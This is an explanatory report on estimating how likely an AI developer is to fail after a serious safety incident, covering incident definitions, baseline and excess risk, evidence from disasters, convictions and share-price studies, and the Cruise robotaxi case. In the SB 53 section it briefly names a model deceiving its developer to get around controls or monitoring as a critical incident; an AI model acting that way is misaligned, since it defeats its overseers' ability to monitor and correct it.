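# How likely an AI developer is to fail after a serious safety incident, and how to estimate it

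## What counts as a serious incident and what counts as failure

An AI developer is a company that builds artificial intelligence systems, such as chatbots, coding agents or self-driving cars, and sells them or runs a service on them. When one of these systems does serious harm, the company may recover. It may also run out of money and close, go through a bankruptcy court, sell itself cheaply to a stronger company, or lose the parent company that funds it. Estimating the chance of these failures is similar to judging whether a borrower will default, but there are far fewer past cases to learn from.

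With so few cases, the estimated failure rate depends heavily on the definitions. If every harmful chatbot reply counts as an incident, developers almost never fail after one. Counting every dismissal of a chief executive as a failure gives many more failures than counting only companies that disappear.

### Serious safety incidents

In this report, a serious safety incident is an event in which a developer's AI system causes, or nearly causes, grave harm to people, property or other organisations, and which becomes known outside the company. No standard definition exists. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in use and finds that they disagree on whether to include events that could have caused harm but did not. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, includes them. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*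 (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out the two terms used by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). An "AI incident" has led to harm, while an "AI hazard" could plausibly lead to it. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report a "serious incident", which it defines as one that has already caused harm of certain kinds: a death or serious damage to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment.

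California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful models, takes a middle position. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text in AGORA's archive of AI laws, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require actual harm. The other is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

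A definition meant for forecasting survival should include near misses, because a regulator can halt a product, and a customer can cancel a contract, over a disaster that almost happened. But the definition also needs a minimum severity. The OECD's automated monitor of news reports picks up somewhere between 10 and 30 AI incidents and hazards a day, according to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, and few of these can have threatened a company's survival. A failure rate calculated from all of them would be close to zero and would not help predict what follows a fatal accident.

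For the developer's survival, four degrees of severity matter:

- Near miss: nobody suffers harm, but grave harm was close.
- Contained harm: the harm is real but limited, and somebody stops it before it becomes grave. It counts as a serious incident only if grave harm was close.
- Grave harm: people die or suffer serious injury, or the damage to property, infrastructure or other organisations is of similar weight. The developer can still pay for it.
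- Harm larger than the company's assets: the damages a court could award exceed everything the developer owns plus its insurance, which makes the company "judgment-proof" in lawyers' language.

Incidents are hard to classify in practice. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) applied criteria for deciding which incidents need an international response to ten documented cases. One was an exposed database on a platform for AI agents. It scored only 2 or 3 on a five-point scale of actual harm, but could have reached 4 or 5 if an attacker had exploited it. On the scale above, it counts as a serious incident with contained harm.

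Whether harm exceeds the company's assets depends on the company as much as on the event. SB 53 sets its threshold for catastrophe at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. It classes a developer as "large" if its yearly revenue exceeds $500 million. A $1 billion loss equals about two years' revenue for a developer just over that line, but only about two weeks' revenue for one fifty times larger by revenue.

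Some harm has no clear beginning. Gomez and colleagues use the term "standing conditions" for small, continuing harms spread over very many users. They cite OpenAI's figure that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A forecast needs a date to count from, and the sensible choice for such harms is the day they became public in a form that others could act on, such as the first lawsuit or a regulator's announcement. Many small harms with one cause then count as one incident. The EU already applies this rule to computer failures at financial firms.

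Publicity is part of the definition because customers, courts and investors cannot react to an incident they have not heard of. But an incident can meet the definition because the state knows of it and still be missing from every public count. Under SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but the state's public-records law does not cover those reports, and the office will publish only anonymised, aggregated information, starting in 2027.

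### Failure

A developer fails if it stops being an independent going concern (a business that expects to carry on trading) within a stated period. This can happen in four ways. In a liquidation, the company stops trading and sells what it owns to pay its creditors. In a bankruptcy sale, a court supervises the sale of the business, often with the product still running. In a distressed takeover, a stronger company buys a developer that could not have gone on alone, so the sale of a healthy developer at a good price does not count as failure. In a closure by the owner, the owner ends the developer's funding and either winds it up or absorbs its staff.

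A bankruptcy sale in the United States often goes through Chapter 11 of the Bankruptcy Code. According to the U.S. Courts' *Chapter 11* guide, the company that files normally keeps control of its assets and continues to operate, and it can borrow new money if the court approves. Filing also starts an "automatic stay", which stops creditors from pursuing debts and claims that arose earlier, including lawsuits by people the company's product had already harmed. One exception lets government agencies keep enforcing their regulatory powers. A developer therefore cannot count on Chapter 11 to lift a halt order, which is a government act that stops it from offering, exporting or operating a product.

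For the next 120 days, which the court can extend to 18 months, only the company may propose a plan for its future. Creditors whose rights the plan would change vote on it. The plan can either reorganise the business or liquidate it in an orderly way. If it reorganises the business, the court's confirmation cancels most of the company's earlier debts. The company needs the court's permission for any sale outside its ordinary business. If losses continue and recovery looks unlikely, the court can convert the case to Chapter 7, a plain liquidation.

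A Chapter 11 filing does not yet count as failure. The company has survived if it reorganises and comes out independent, even if its shareholders have lost everything. If it sells its business, it has failed on the date of the sale. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reported that the chatbot company Character.AI was still running its service when it filed and began looking for a buyer.

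A developer has not failed just because it withdraws a product or dismisses its chief executive. Either step may be expensive, but the company still has its other income, most of its staff and its legal duties to the people it harmed, and managers and boards often take such steps to keep the company going. General Motors' robotaxi unit Cruise lost its California licence, its leaders and about a quarter of its workforce after a 2023 crash, but it survived until GM stopped funding it, as ABC News reported in *GM to retreat from robotaxis*.

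A serious incident can cause an AI developer to fail in three ways. The company can run out of cash because repairs and lost sales drain its funds faster than it can raise more from nervous investors. Regulators or courts can stop it from operating through halt orders, or bankrupt it through fines or damages. Or customers and staff can leave until the remaining business cannot cover its costs.

### Baseline risk and excess risk

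The quantity to estimate is

P(failure within T months | incident)

or, in words, the probability that a developer fails within T months, given that it has had a serious safety incident. The count of months starts on the day the incident becomes public.

This figure includes failures that the incident did not cause. Young technology companies fail often, and some of those that have an accident were going to fail anyway. The baseline risk is the chance that the same developer would have failed in the same period with no incident. The excess risk is what remains after subtracting it:

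excess risk = P(failure within T months | incident) − baseline risk

Nobody can observe the baseline for a developer that has had an incident, so an estimator has to infer it from similar companies that had none, or from the developer's own finances just before the incident.

The self-driving developer Argo AI shows how much this can matter. According to Quartz, Ford committed $1 billion to it in 2017, Volkswagen agreed to invest $2.6 billion in 2020, and it was valued at $7.5 billion in July 2020. In August 2022 the company set up an independent panel to oversee the safe deployment of its cars (Hope, 2022, *Argo AI Moves to Reassure Public on Driverless Tech*), and it closed less than three months later.

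The reasons were financial, and Ford's executives did not blame an accident. Ford had decided to put its money into driver-assistance features it could sell sooner, and its finance chief, John Lawler, expected to wait more than five years for a return on full self-driving. Naughton and Raymunt (2022), in *Ford and Volkswagen pull the plug on robocar unit Argo AI*, reported that Ford's decision led Volkswagen to leave as well. Argo had been considering a stock-market listing 18 months earlier, but by the autumn of 2022 it could find no other investors, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion.

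Suppose one of Argo's cars had badly injured a pedestrian in August 2022. Ford's calculations would have been the same, and Argo would very probably still have closed in October. Anyone compiling cases later would have recorded a developer that failed within three months of a serious incident, and might well have concluded that the crash caused the failure. But the excess risk from the crash would have been close to zero, because the baseline risk was already close to one.

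The baseline also depends on how the whole industry is doing. Shares in Aurora Innovation, another self-driving developer, had lost about 80 percent of their value that year. In CBS News' *Ford disbands Argo AI autonomous vehicle unit, posts loss*, the analyst Sam Abuelsamid expected more companies in the business to run out of cash or be absorbed by larger competitors. A failure rate taken from robotaxi companies in 2022 would therefore overstate how much an accident raises a developer's risk of failure in a year when investors are more willing to fund the industry.

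### The time window

A probability of failure means little without a time horizon, T. Suppose a developer that has had no incident has a 0.5 percent chance of failing in each month it survives to. After an incident, the monthly chance rises to 1 percent for the first six months, while the developer runs on existing cash. It then rises to 2.5 percent from month 7 to month 24, as contracts come up for renewal and lawsuits advance, before returning to 0.5 percent.

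The company's chance of surviving T months is the product of its survival chances for each month. The baseline risk of failure within T months is therefore 1 − 0.995^T. The risk of failure within 24 months of the incident is 1 − (0.99^6 × 0.975^18), or about 40 percent.

| T | Baseline risk | Risk after the incident | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3% | 6% | 3 points |
| 24 months | 11% | 40% | 29 points |
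| 60 months | 26% | 50% | 24 points |

At six months, the incident appears to add almost no risk of failure. At 24 months, it has more than tripled the risk. At 60 months, the total risk is highest, but the excess due to the incident has shrunk because the developer might well have failed by then anyway. As the window lengthens, the total can only grow, but the excess can rise or fall. Two forecasters who both report "the risk from the incident" may therefore disagree by a factor of ten only because they chose different windows.

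### Who needs the estimate

A customer whose product is built on a developer's model mostly wants to know whether the service will still run in six or twelve months. It should count a withdrawn product as a loss, even though the developer has not failed, but it can ignore a takeover that doesn't change the service. Investors need the total risk over the years they plan to hold their shares. They should also count a Chapter 11 reorganisation as a bad outcome, since it can leave shareholders with nothing.

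An insurer that covers customers against the loss of a supplier also needs the total risk over the policy year, plus the excess risk to decide how much an incident should add to the premium. The excess risk over a long window is most useful to lawmakers, because lawsuits take years and only the excess risk measures how much an incident itself endangers a company. Lawmakers also need to separate liquidations from takeovers, because a buyer may take on the duty to compensate victims, while a liquidated company can pay them only from the sale of its assets.

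## How companies in other industries fared after disasters, convictions and cyberattacks

AI developers have had so few incidents that anyone estimating their failure rate has to use data from other industries. Some researchers count how many businesses closed after a disaster, a criminal conviction or a wave of injury claims. Others measure how far share prices fell. Closure counts are more directly relevant to forecasting failure, but good ones are rare, and the most famous figure cannot be traced to any study.

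### The 40 percent claim

The widely repeated statistic that 40 percent of businesses never reopen after a disaster is hard to trace. Writers usually credit it to the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), but the risk consultant Geary Sikich reports in *The 40% Myth* that he could never find the FEMA study, and that a colleague searched for the number's origin for many years without success.

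The versions in circulation disagree. In one, 40 percent of businesses never reopen and another 25 percent fail within a year, for a total of 65 percent. In another, 40 percent never reopen and roughly 70 percent of the rest close within two years, for a total of about 82 percent. In a third, credited to the US Small Business Administration, over 90 percent fail within two years. Sikich could not find a source for that version either.

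A British consultant, Nick Simms, tried to trace a similar figure, that 80 percent of companies go out of business within two years of a major disaster. He followed it back through a disaster-recovery firm, IBM and Price Waterhouse to the University of Texas in the 1970s, but found no original research. His father then remembered working on a study at Britain's Fire Research Station in the early 1950s that found the same 80 percent. The study covered fires and explosions at a time when most companies were manufacturers and most had a single building that served as both factory and warehouse, so a company that lost its building had nowhere left to make or store its goods.

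Sikich thinks this study may be the origin of the 40 percent claim. The evidence is weak because it relies on one man's memory of work done decades earlier, which gave a different number. Even an accurate 40 percent figure would include the baseline risk of failure. To measure the excess risk, a study would have to compare the affected businesses with similar ones that the disaster didn't affect.

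### Shops and hotels after Hurricane Katrina

Hurricane Katrina provided such a group in 2005. On the Mississippi coast, wind and storm surge flattened some streets and left others nearby intact. *Taken by Storm* (2013), by Emek Basker, an economist at the University of Missouri, and Javier Miranda of the US Census Bureau, treated this as a natural experiment, meaning an event outside the researchers' control that divides subjects into affected and unaffected groups more or less at random. The paper left out New Orleans because so many people moved away from Louisiana that researchers could not separate the effect of a wrecked building from the effect of lost customers. Mississippi's population mostly stayed, and air traffic to the coast recovered within a few months.

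The researchers used a Census Bureau database of every private employer outside farming to identify all the shops, restaurants and hotels in Mississippi with a payroll in 2004. These businesses are tied to their premises, unlike a lawyer, who can work from another office after a storm. The researchers converted the addresses into map coordinates, which worked for more than 85 percent of establishments in each of the four damaged counties. They then overlaid the coordinates on damage maps that FEMA had made by remote sensing in the two weeks after landfall. This gave them 13,397 establishments, of which about 450 were in areas of extensive or catastrophic damage and about 470 in areas of limited or moderate damage.

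An establishment counted as closed if it had a payroll in 2004 but none in 2006 or any later year, so a restaurant that shut for a year to rebuild and then reopened counted as a survivor. Basker and Miranda also checked that the storm had not happened to hit weaker businesses. Damaged and undamaged establishments had been similar in size and age before the storm, and between 2002 and 2004 those in the areas Katrina later devastated had closed no more often than others.

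In the undamaged counties, about 9 percent of establishments closed each year through ordinary turnover. In the most heavily damaged areas, the storm cut the number of active establishments by about 40 percent. That is close to the famous figure, but it applies only to places where most buildings had been destroyed, and it includes businesses that would have closed anyway. Basker and Miranda estimate that damaged businesses were 20 to 25 percentage points less likely to survive than undamaged ones. Limited or moderate damage had no detectable effect on closures.

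The excess also depended on who owned the establishment. Basker and Miranda estimated the chance of closing with a regression, a statistical model that compares damaged and undamaged establishments within the same county and allows for differences among 110 types of business. For heavy damage, their coefficients give

excess chance of closing, in percentage points = 21.1 − 2.2 × ln(n)

where n is the number of establishments the owning firm had nationwide and ln is the natural logarithm. A separate regression on the firm's age in years, a, gives 25.4 − 3.7 × ln(a). The table applies both formulas to closures between 2004 and 2006.

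| Owner of the heavily damaged establishment | Excess chance of closing |
|---|---|
| Firm with 1 establishment | 21 points |
| Firm with 10 | 16 points |
| Firm with 100 | 11 points |
| Firm with 1,000 | 6 points |
| Firm 1 year old | 25 points |
| Firm 5 years old | 19 points |
| Firm 20 years old | 14 points |

Large firms tend to be old, so the advantages of size and age overlap and should not be added together. The table also understates how much safer large firms were, because it counts closed establishments rather than failed firms. If a chain of 1,000 shops gives up one ruined shop, the study records a closure even though the chain survives. About two-thirds of the establishments in the sample belonged to firms with no other establishment, for which closing the establishment was nearly the same as closing the firm.

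Size could matter because large firms are better run or because they can get money more easily. An early draft of *Taken by Storm* (Basker and Miranda, 2012) separated these explanations by controlling for productivity, measured as the ratio of an establishment's revenue to its payroll in 2002. Establishments in large chains were still more likely to recover than equally productive ones in smaller firms. The published version (Basker and Miranda, 2018) found that survival was lowest for small firms and for less productive establishments. It used evidence from a survey of business owners to link small firms' disadvantage to financial constraints.

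The 2012 draft included another test of access to credit. Damaged establishments nearer to a bank were more likely to recover, particularly if they stood alone or belonged to a small chain. Since banks cluster in busy streets, where recovery might be easier for other reasons, the researchers repeated the test with distance to the nearest dentist. That distance was only weakly related to recovery, and the relationship did not vary with firm size. This supports the idea that access to credit helped businesses recover, but the draft was preliminary, and the December 2013 version omits the bank test.

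The 2013 version looks instead at businesses with a single owner. Heavy damage raised the chance of closing by 17 percentage points if the owner was a man and by 37 if the owner was a woman. Basker and Miranda suggest that women may have had less access to credit, but they acknowledge that some owners may have been less willing to take on debt. Many small-business owners turned down government loans at low or zero interest because they worried about repaying them. The estimate also has a wide margin of error because only 1,887 businesses in the state were in this group and few of them suffered heavy damage.

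The extra closures continued after the first two years. Among single-establishment firms still open in 2006, those in heavily damaged areas were 9 percentage points more likely than undamaged ones to close by 2008. Between 2008 and 2010, they were 3 percentage points less likely to close. Basker and Miranda call this a "cleansing" effect, because the weakest businesses had already gone and those that had rebuilt were the more profitable and determined ones. A company that has survived the first years after a shock therefore deserves a lower estimate of its risk of failure than one that has just been hit.

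The effect was strongest for young firms. In the regression on age, one-year-old firms that survived heavy damage were 16 percentage points less likely to close between 2008 and 2010, which is the headline result. The same coefficients imply an advantage of 7 points for a five-year-old firm and none for a firm about 20 years old. Older firms had been able to rebuild even when the business was weak, and some of them closed later, so a large cash reserve can either prevent a failure or only postpone it.

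*Taken by Storm* (Basker and Miranda, 2014), another version of the paper, also found that surviving businesses suffered when damaged neighbours closed for good, presumably because fewer people came to the street. This increased the storm's total effect over time, and the worst-hit parts of the coast had not recovered after five years despite federal and state help.

Hurricane Katrina is good evidence about one way an incident can make a company fail, by leaving it without enough cash for repairs. It provides little evidence about the loss of trust, because nobody blamed a hotel for the hurricane and guests had no reason to avoid it once it reopened. An AI developer whose system has hurt people has to pay for repairs and also persuade customers to come back.

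### Convicted companies and Arthur Andersen

A criminal conviction is a severe public finding of fault, so convicted companies help show whether a business can survive being blamed. For years, American lawyers and prosecutors assumed that a conviction could be a "corporate death penalty". The US Department of Justice therefore often used deferred prosecution agreements, in which prosecutors hold back or drop charges if a company meets conditions such as adopting a programme to prevent further offences.

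The lawyer Gabriel Markoff (2012), in *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, tested the assumption. He took the public companies in a database of convicted organisations that the law professor Brandon Garrett had compiled, and looked up what had happened to those convicted between 2001 and 2010. Corporate Crime Reporter's *The Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* gives the counts from the 2012 draft:

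| What happened to the company | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Still in business, same stock exchange, no merger or change of name | 36 | 71% |
| Merged or sold on favourable terms | 11 | 22% |
| Failed | 4 | 8% |
| All convicted public companies | 51 | 100% |

Markoff concluded that none of the four failures resulted from the conviction. The total risk of failure was about 8 percent, and the excess risk from the conviction was zero or too small to detect among 51 companies. The 8 percent doesn't cover a fixed period, because a company convicted in 2001 had about eleven years in which to fail before Markoff wrote, and one convicted in 2010 had about two. Markoff had no matched group of unconvicted companies, so the finding of zero excess risk depends on his judgement of why each of the four companies failed.

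The larger problem is that prosecutors' decisions shaped the sample. Alexander and Arlen point out in *Does Conviction Matter?* that federal prosecutors often choose not to convict publicly held firms, and that Justice Department policy encourages them to use agreements instead. If prosecutors spared the companies they thought a conviction would destroy, the 51 they convicted were the ones more likely to survive. Even Markoff, who wanted prosecutors to seek more convictions, advised keeping deferred prosecution for cases in which a conviction would threaten the company's core business.

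Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron, was such a case. It was one of the five largest accounting firms in the United States, with about 28,000 American partners and employees. Markoff's count does not include Andersen because it was a partnership, not a public company.

Enron was Andersen's second-largest client. It paid Andersen more than $50 million in 2000, and both sides expected the fees to pass $100 million a year, according to Landsman (2003), in *Death of an Accountant*. In October 2001, as problems with Enron's accounts emerged and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, opened an inquiry, Andersen staff started destroying Enron documents. Brickey (2003), in *Andersen's Fall from Grace*, describes what followed. Andersen publicly disclosed the shredding on January 10, 2002. Prosecutors indicted the firm for obstruction of justice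 on March 14, and a jury convicted it in June. By the end of August, less than eight months after the disclosure, Andersen had closed its public auditing practice, and fewer than 3,000 people remained, mostly to collect debts, cancel leases and defend lawsuits.

As an audit firm, Andersen was unusually exposed to a criminal conviction. Under SEC rules, a convicted firm could not audit public companies without a waiver, and the SEC would not promise Andersen one. State regulators could also take away its licences. The conviction therefore removed Andersen's right to sell its main product, whereas a manufacturer convicted of fraud can normally keep manufacturing.

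The value of an audit also depends on investors' trust that the auditor is independent and careful. Once investors doubted Andersen, its clients had a reason to leave. A commentary from the Mises Institute describes a small comparison of 20 Andersen clients with 20 other companies, matched by industry and size. Even before the indictment, investors appeared to value Andersen's clients about 6 percent lower. For a company worth $10 billion, that discount would be $600 million, far more than the cost of changing auditors, and four other large firms could take over the work.

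Andersen also had a poor record before the crisis. In June 2001 it settled SEC charges over false audit reports for Waste Management, with a $7 million fine and a court order not to break securities law again. About a month earlier it had agreed to pay $110 million to shareholders of another client, Sunbeam. Brickey argues that this history helps explain why prosecutors insisted on charging the whole firm.

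Attempts to rescue Andersen failed. Paul Volcker, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, proposed splitting the auditing and consulting businesses and replacing the top management. His plan required prosecutors to drop the case and partners to stay at a smaller, less profitable firm. Two rivals, Deloitte and Ernst & Young, had ended merger talks by mid-March because they feared taking on Andersen's liabilities. That ruled out a distressed takeover, which might have saved the whole business, and the national firms bought most of Andersen's practices separately, according to The Washington Times' *Arthur Andersen*. The US Supreme Court later overturned the conviction, but Diermeier and Crawford note that the firm had ceased to exist by then.

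It is hard to say how much of this the criminal case caused. Andersen's lawyers called the indictment a death sentence. The Justice Department answered that the firm's misconduct, not the prosecution, had endangered its reputation. Clients were already leaving in large numbers before the indictment, which supports the department's view. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Arthur Andersen Corporate Criminal Liability* quotes the law professor Samuel Buell, who describes the firm as already badly damaged by Enron and contrasts it with BP and Siemens, which survived their criminal cases. But because Andersen might lose the right to audit, its remaining clients had little reason to wait for the verdict. Most likely, the scandal alone would have shrunk Andersen badly, and the prosecution took away its chance of recovering.

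Markoff's count is compatible with Andersen's collapse. Most convicted companies survive because their main business remains legal and their customers stay, whereas Andersen lost both its customers and its ability to legally carry on its main business. For an AI developer, a forecaster therefore first needs to know whether the incident threatens its permission to operate or the trust on which its main product depends. If it threatens neither, the record of convicted public companies is a fair starting point.

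### Mass injury claims

A conviction usually brings one penalty, but an AI product with millions of users could bring thousands of separate injury claims. The largest American example is asbestos, a mineral fibre that causes cancer and lung disease and was once common in insulation. In *Asbestos Litigation* (2005), Carroll, Hensler and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, counted at least 8,400 organisations that had been sued. At least 73 of them had gone bankrupt by mid-2004.

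That is 0.9 percent, but the figure doesn't apply to a developer at the centre of a disaster, because most of the 8,400 companies had only a minor connection with asbestos. Claimants sued many of them only after the main manufacturers had run out of money. Companies that had made asbestos insulation went bankrupt at a much higher rate. Some of the 73 bankruptcies also weren't failures in the sense used here. Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos manufacturer, filed for Chapter 11 in 1982 and came out of it in 1988 as an operating company, with a trust to pay victims.

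The timing of the bankruptcies is more useful than the percentage. The first asbestos bankruptcy came in 1976, and about half of the 73 came after 1999. Asbestos diseases take decades to appear, which explains much of that delay, and harm from an AI system may appear sooner. Even so, a count that stopped two or five years after the first lawsuits would have missed nearly all the companies that asbestos eventually bankrupted.

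### What share prices show

Closures of large companies are so rare that many researchers study share prices instead. Their usual tool is the event study, which compares a company's share return around an event with the return that investors would have expected without it. It works in five steps:

1. Fix the day on which the public first learned of the event.
2. Take an earlier period, often about a year of trading days, and estimate how the company's shares normally move with the market. The usual model is R = α + β × M, where R is the share's daily return, M is the market's return, and α and β are the estimated numbers.
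3. For each day around the event, use the model to calculate the expected return and subtract it from the actual one. The remainder is the abnormal return.
4. Add up the abnormal returns over a short window, such as the day before the event to the day after.
5. Average the totals across all the companies in the study, and test whether the average differs from zero by more than chance would explain.

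Suppose a company's α is zero and its β is 1.2, which means its shares usually move 1.2 times as much as the market. On the day it discloses an accident, the market falls by 1 percent and the shares fall by 5.2 percent. The model predicts a fall of 1.2 percent, so the abnormal return is −4 percent. If the company was worth $10 billion and no other news about it came out that day, investors took about $400 million off its value because of the accident.

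#### Catastrophes

*The Impact of Catastrophes on Shareholder Value* (1996), by Rory Knight and Deborah Pretty of Templeton College, Oxford, tracked the shares of 15 companies for a year after each suffered a disaster. The companies that recovered lost about 5 percent of their value at first, but after 50 trading days their shares were about 5 percent above where they would have been without the disaster. Those that did not recover lost about 11 percent at first and were down almost 15 percent after a year.

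Knight and Pretty linked the poorer results to large numbers of deaths and to evidence that managers were responsible for the accident or for lapses in safety. They explained the recoveries by saying that a catastrophe gives investors an unusual chance to see how good the managers are. Some companies handled the catastrophe so well that investors thought more highly of the whole business.

This explanation is plausible, but 15 cases are too few to separate the effect of deaths from the effect of fault, since accidents that kill many people also prompt the most thorough search for someone to blame. Knight and Pretty also sorted the companies by how their shares performed afterwards, and any companies sorted that way will show a gap between the groups, even if it is due entirely to luck. The study shows that a large company can regain its value after a catastrophe, but an investor could not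 use it in the first week to predict which group a company will join.

#### Cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are more common than industrial disasters, and they resemble many AI incidents in that a technical fault harms the company's own customers. *The Effect of Internet Security Breach Announcements on Market Value* (Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan, 2004) examined 66 breaches and found that the companies lost an average of 2.1 percent of their market value within two days of the announcement. *The Economic Cost of Publicly Announced Information Security Breaches* (Campbell, Gordon and colleagues, 2003) covered 43 breaches and found only limited evidence of a loss overall. Share prices fell clearly, by more than 5 percent, only where somebody had gained access to confidential data.

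The simplest statistical tests make averages of this size look more certain than they are. Share prices swing more widely than usual when there is important news, so a margin of error based on the quiet months before an attack is too narrow. Attacks also tend to come in clusters and often hit companies in the same industry. The companies' abnormal returns then move together, so each extra event adds less information than the tests assume.

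The size of this second problem is easy to calculate. If N events have an average correlation of ρ with one another, the true variance of the average return is larger than the simple test assumes by a factor of

1 + (N − 1) × ρ

With 66 events and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is 4.25, and the margin of error roughly doubles. An average loss that seemed to be three standard errors from zero, which is strong evidence, is then only one and a half from zero, which is weak evidence. Individual companies may still have suffered badly, but a forecaster should not assume that a typical cyberattack does lasting damage to a large company's value.

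#### AI failures

Event studies can also measure how listed companies' share prices react when an AI system they use goes wrong, for instance when a bank's automated lending model discriminates against applicants. The number of events limits how small an effect these studies can detect. If a company's daily abnormal return has a standard deviation of 2 percent, its return over a three-day window has a standard deviation of about 3.5 percent. The standard error of the average abnormal return is then 3.5 percent divided by the square root of the number of events. The average has to be about twice its standard error before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

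| Number of events | Standard error of the average | Smallest loss the study could reliably detect |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5% | about 3% |
| 120 | 0.3% | about 0.6% |

A study of 120 failures could therefore detect a loss well below the 2.1 percent that Cavusoglu and colleagues reported for security breaches, but a study of five companies would probably miss it. A study of five can also overstate the typical loss. If one company falls by 15 percent and the other four do not move, the average loss is 3 percent. If all five are financial firms, a general fall in bank shares that week can be mistaken for the effect of AI.

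Even a large study of this kind would cover companies that use AI, not those that develop it. A bank whose lending model fails can replace it and go on taking deposits, but the model's developer may have no other product.

#### Lost value and failure

A fall in a company's share price measures how much value investors think it has lost, not how likely it is to fail. Under simple assumptions, though, the size of the fall limits how much investors could have raised their estimate of the chance of failure. Suppose the shares will be worth S if the company survives and nothing if it fails, and investors put the chance of failure at p. The shares are then worth (1 − p) × S. If an incident raises p from 5 to 7 percent and changes nothing else, the price falls by 2.1 percent. A fall of that size after a breach therefore suggests that investors raised their estimate by about two percentage points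 at most. The true increase is probably smaller, because fines, repairs and lost sales also reduce S.

The limit no longer holds if shareholders would recover something in a failure. If a rescuer would pay half of S in a distressed takeover, a 2 percent fall in the price could reflect a four-percentage-point rise in the chance of failure. This exception matters for AI developers because many of them would have a buyer of some kind.

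Share prices also exist only for listed companies, which are mostly larger and older than the average business and can raise money more easily, while Katrina's damage was most dangerous to small, young firms. Neither Argo AI nor Cruise was listed, so an event study could have measured only how their closures affected the shares of their owners (Ford and Volkswagen for Argo AI, GM for Cruise). An owner's shares can rise on the day it stops funding a loss-making subsidiary.

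## What happened to AI developers that had serious incidents

Two AI developers, General Motors' robotaxi unit Cruise and the chatbot company Character.AI, have failed or are about to fail after a serious safety incident. Uber's self-driving unit is a disputed third case, because Uber sold it less than three years after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian. OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo all had incidents in 2026 and are still operating.

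Cruise and Character.AI were both losing a lot of money before the public learned of the harm, so either the losses or the incident could explain why they failed. The best evidence for telling these causes apart is what each company said, what else was going wrong, and how similar companies that had no incident fared.

### Cruise

On October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the Cruise car's detection system did not detect that she was underneath. The car then tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

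Cruise gave regulators an incomplete account of the crash. In a video call the next morning, its employees described the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, without mentioning the dragging. They tried to play a video that showed it, but a technical fault cut off that part. Cruise's written report that afternoon also left out the dragging. The company gave NHTSA the full video the same day but did not correct the written account, even in a further report ten days after the crash.

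California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, also met Cruise on October 3. It later wrote in its suspension order that Cruise had failed to disclose the attempt to pull over, which may have injured the woman further. On October 24 the DMV indefinitely suspended the two permits that allowed Cruise to operate without a human driver. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gave two reasons: the cars were not safe enough for public roads, and the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test in California with a safety driver, and it chose to take its driverless cars off the road in other states as well.

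Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate why regulators had not heard about the dragging. The firm found no intentional deceit and put much of the blame on a poor internet connection (SiliconANGLE, 2024). But it also criticised Cruise's managers for an "us versus them" attitude to regulators and for focusing narrowly on the company's reputation after they realised that officials had not seen the whole video (Fortune, 2024).

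In November 2024 Cruise accepted responsibility for a federal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede or influence an investigation, which went further than the law firm's findings. Prosecutors agreed to defer the case for three years if Cruise paid a $500,000 fine and ran a safety compliance programme.

The other direct costs were also small for a company of Cruise's size. NHTSA imposed a civil penalty of $1.5 million over the incomplete reports, and Fortune (2024) put the settlement with the injured woman at between $8 million and $12 million. With the criminal fine, the total was $10 million to $14 million. Cruise lost $2.7 billion in 2023, or about $7.4 million a day, so the fines and settlement equaled less than two days of losses.

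The disruption to the business cost far more. Silicon UK's *Cruise Faces $1bn Spending Cut By Parent GM* reported $500 million in restructuring costs for the last quarter of 2023, when Cruise was cutting staff, on top of the $2.7 billion loss. GM planned to spend about $1 billion less on Cruise in 2024, but its chief executive, Mary Barra, promised to relaunch the service. By late 2024 Cruise was testing cars again in Houston and other cities.

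On December 10, 2024, 14 months after the collision, GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi business. It planned to buy out Cruise's remaining outside shareholders and merge Cruise's engineers with its own driver-assistance teams. Since GM bought control in 2016, Cruise had had operating losses of more than $10 billion on revenue of less than $500 million, according to KQED's *After Losing Billions, GM Ends Effort to Develop Cruise Robotaxis*. GM's shares rose by about 3 percent after the announcement, which suggests that investors thought Cruise was worth less than GM would have had to keep spending on it.

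### How much the crash contributed

General Motors attributed its decision to stop funding Cruise's robotaxis to growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business (*GM to refocus autonomous driving development on personal vehicles*, 2024). It did not blame the crash. GM's finance chief, Paul Jacobson, added that the company had spent the past year reviewing its strategy and talking to potential investors. He said none of the options served GM's shareholders, mainly because a robotaxi service would need much more capital on top of the $10 billion already invested (S&P Global, *General Motors plans to no longer fund Cruise's robo-taxi development*). A company has obvious reasons to present a closure as a business decision, so GM's silence is weak evidence that the crash didn't matter.

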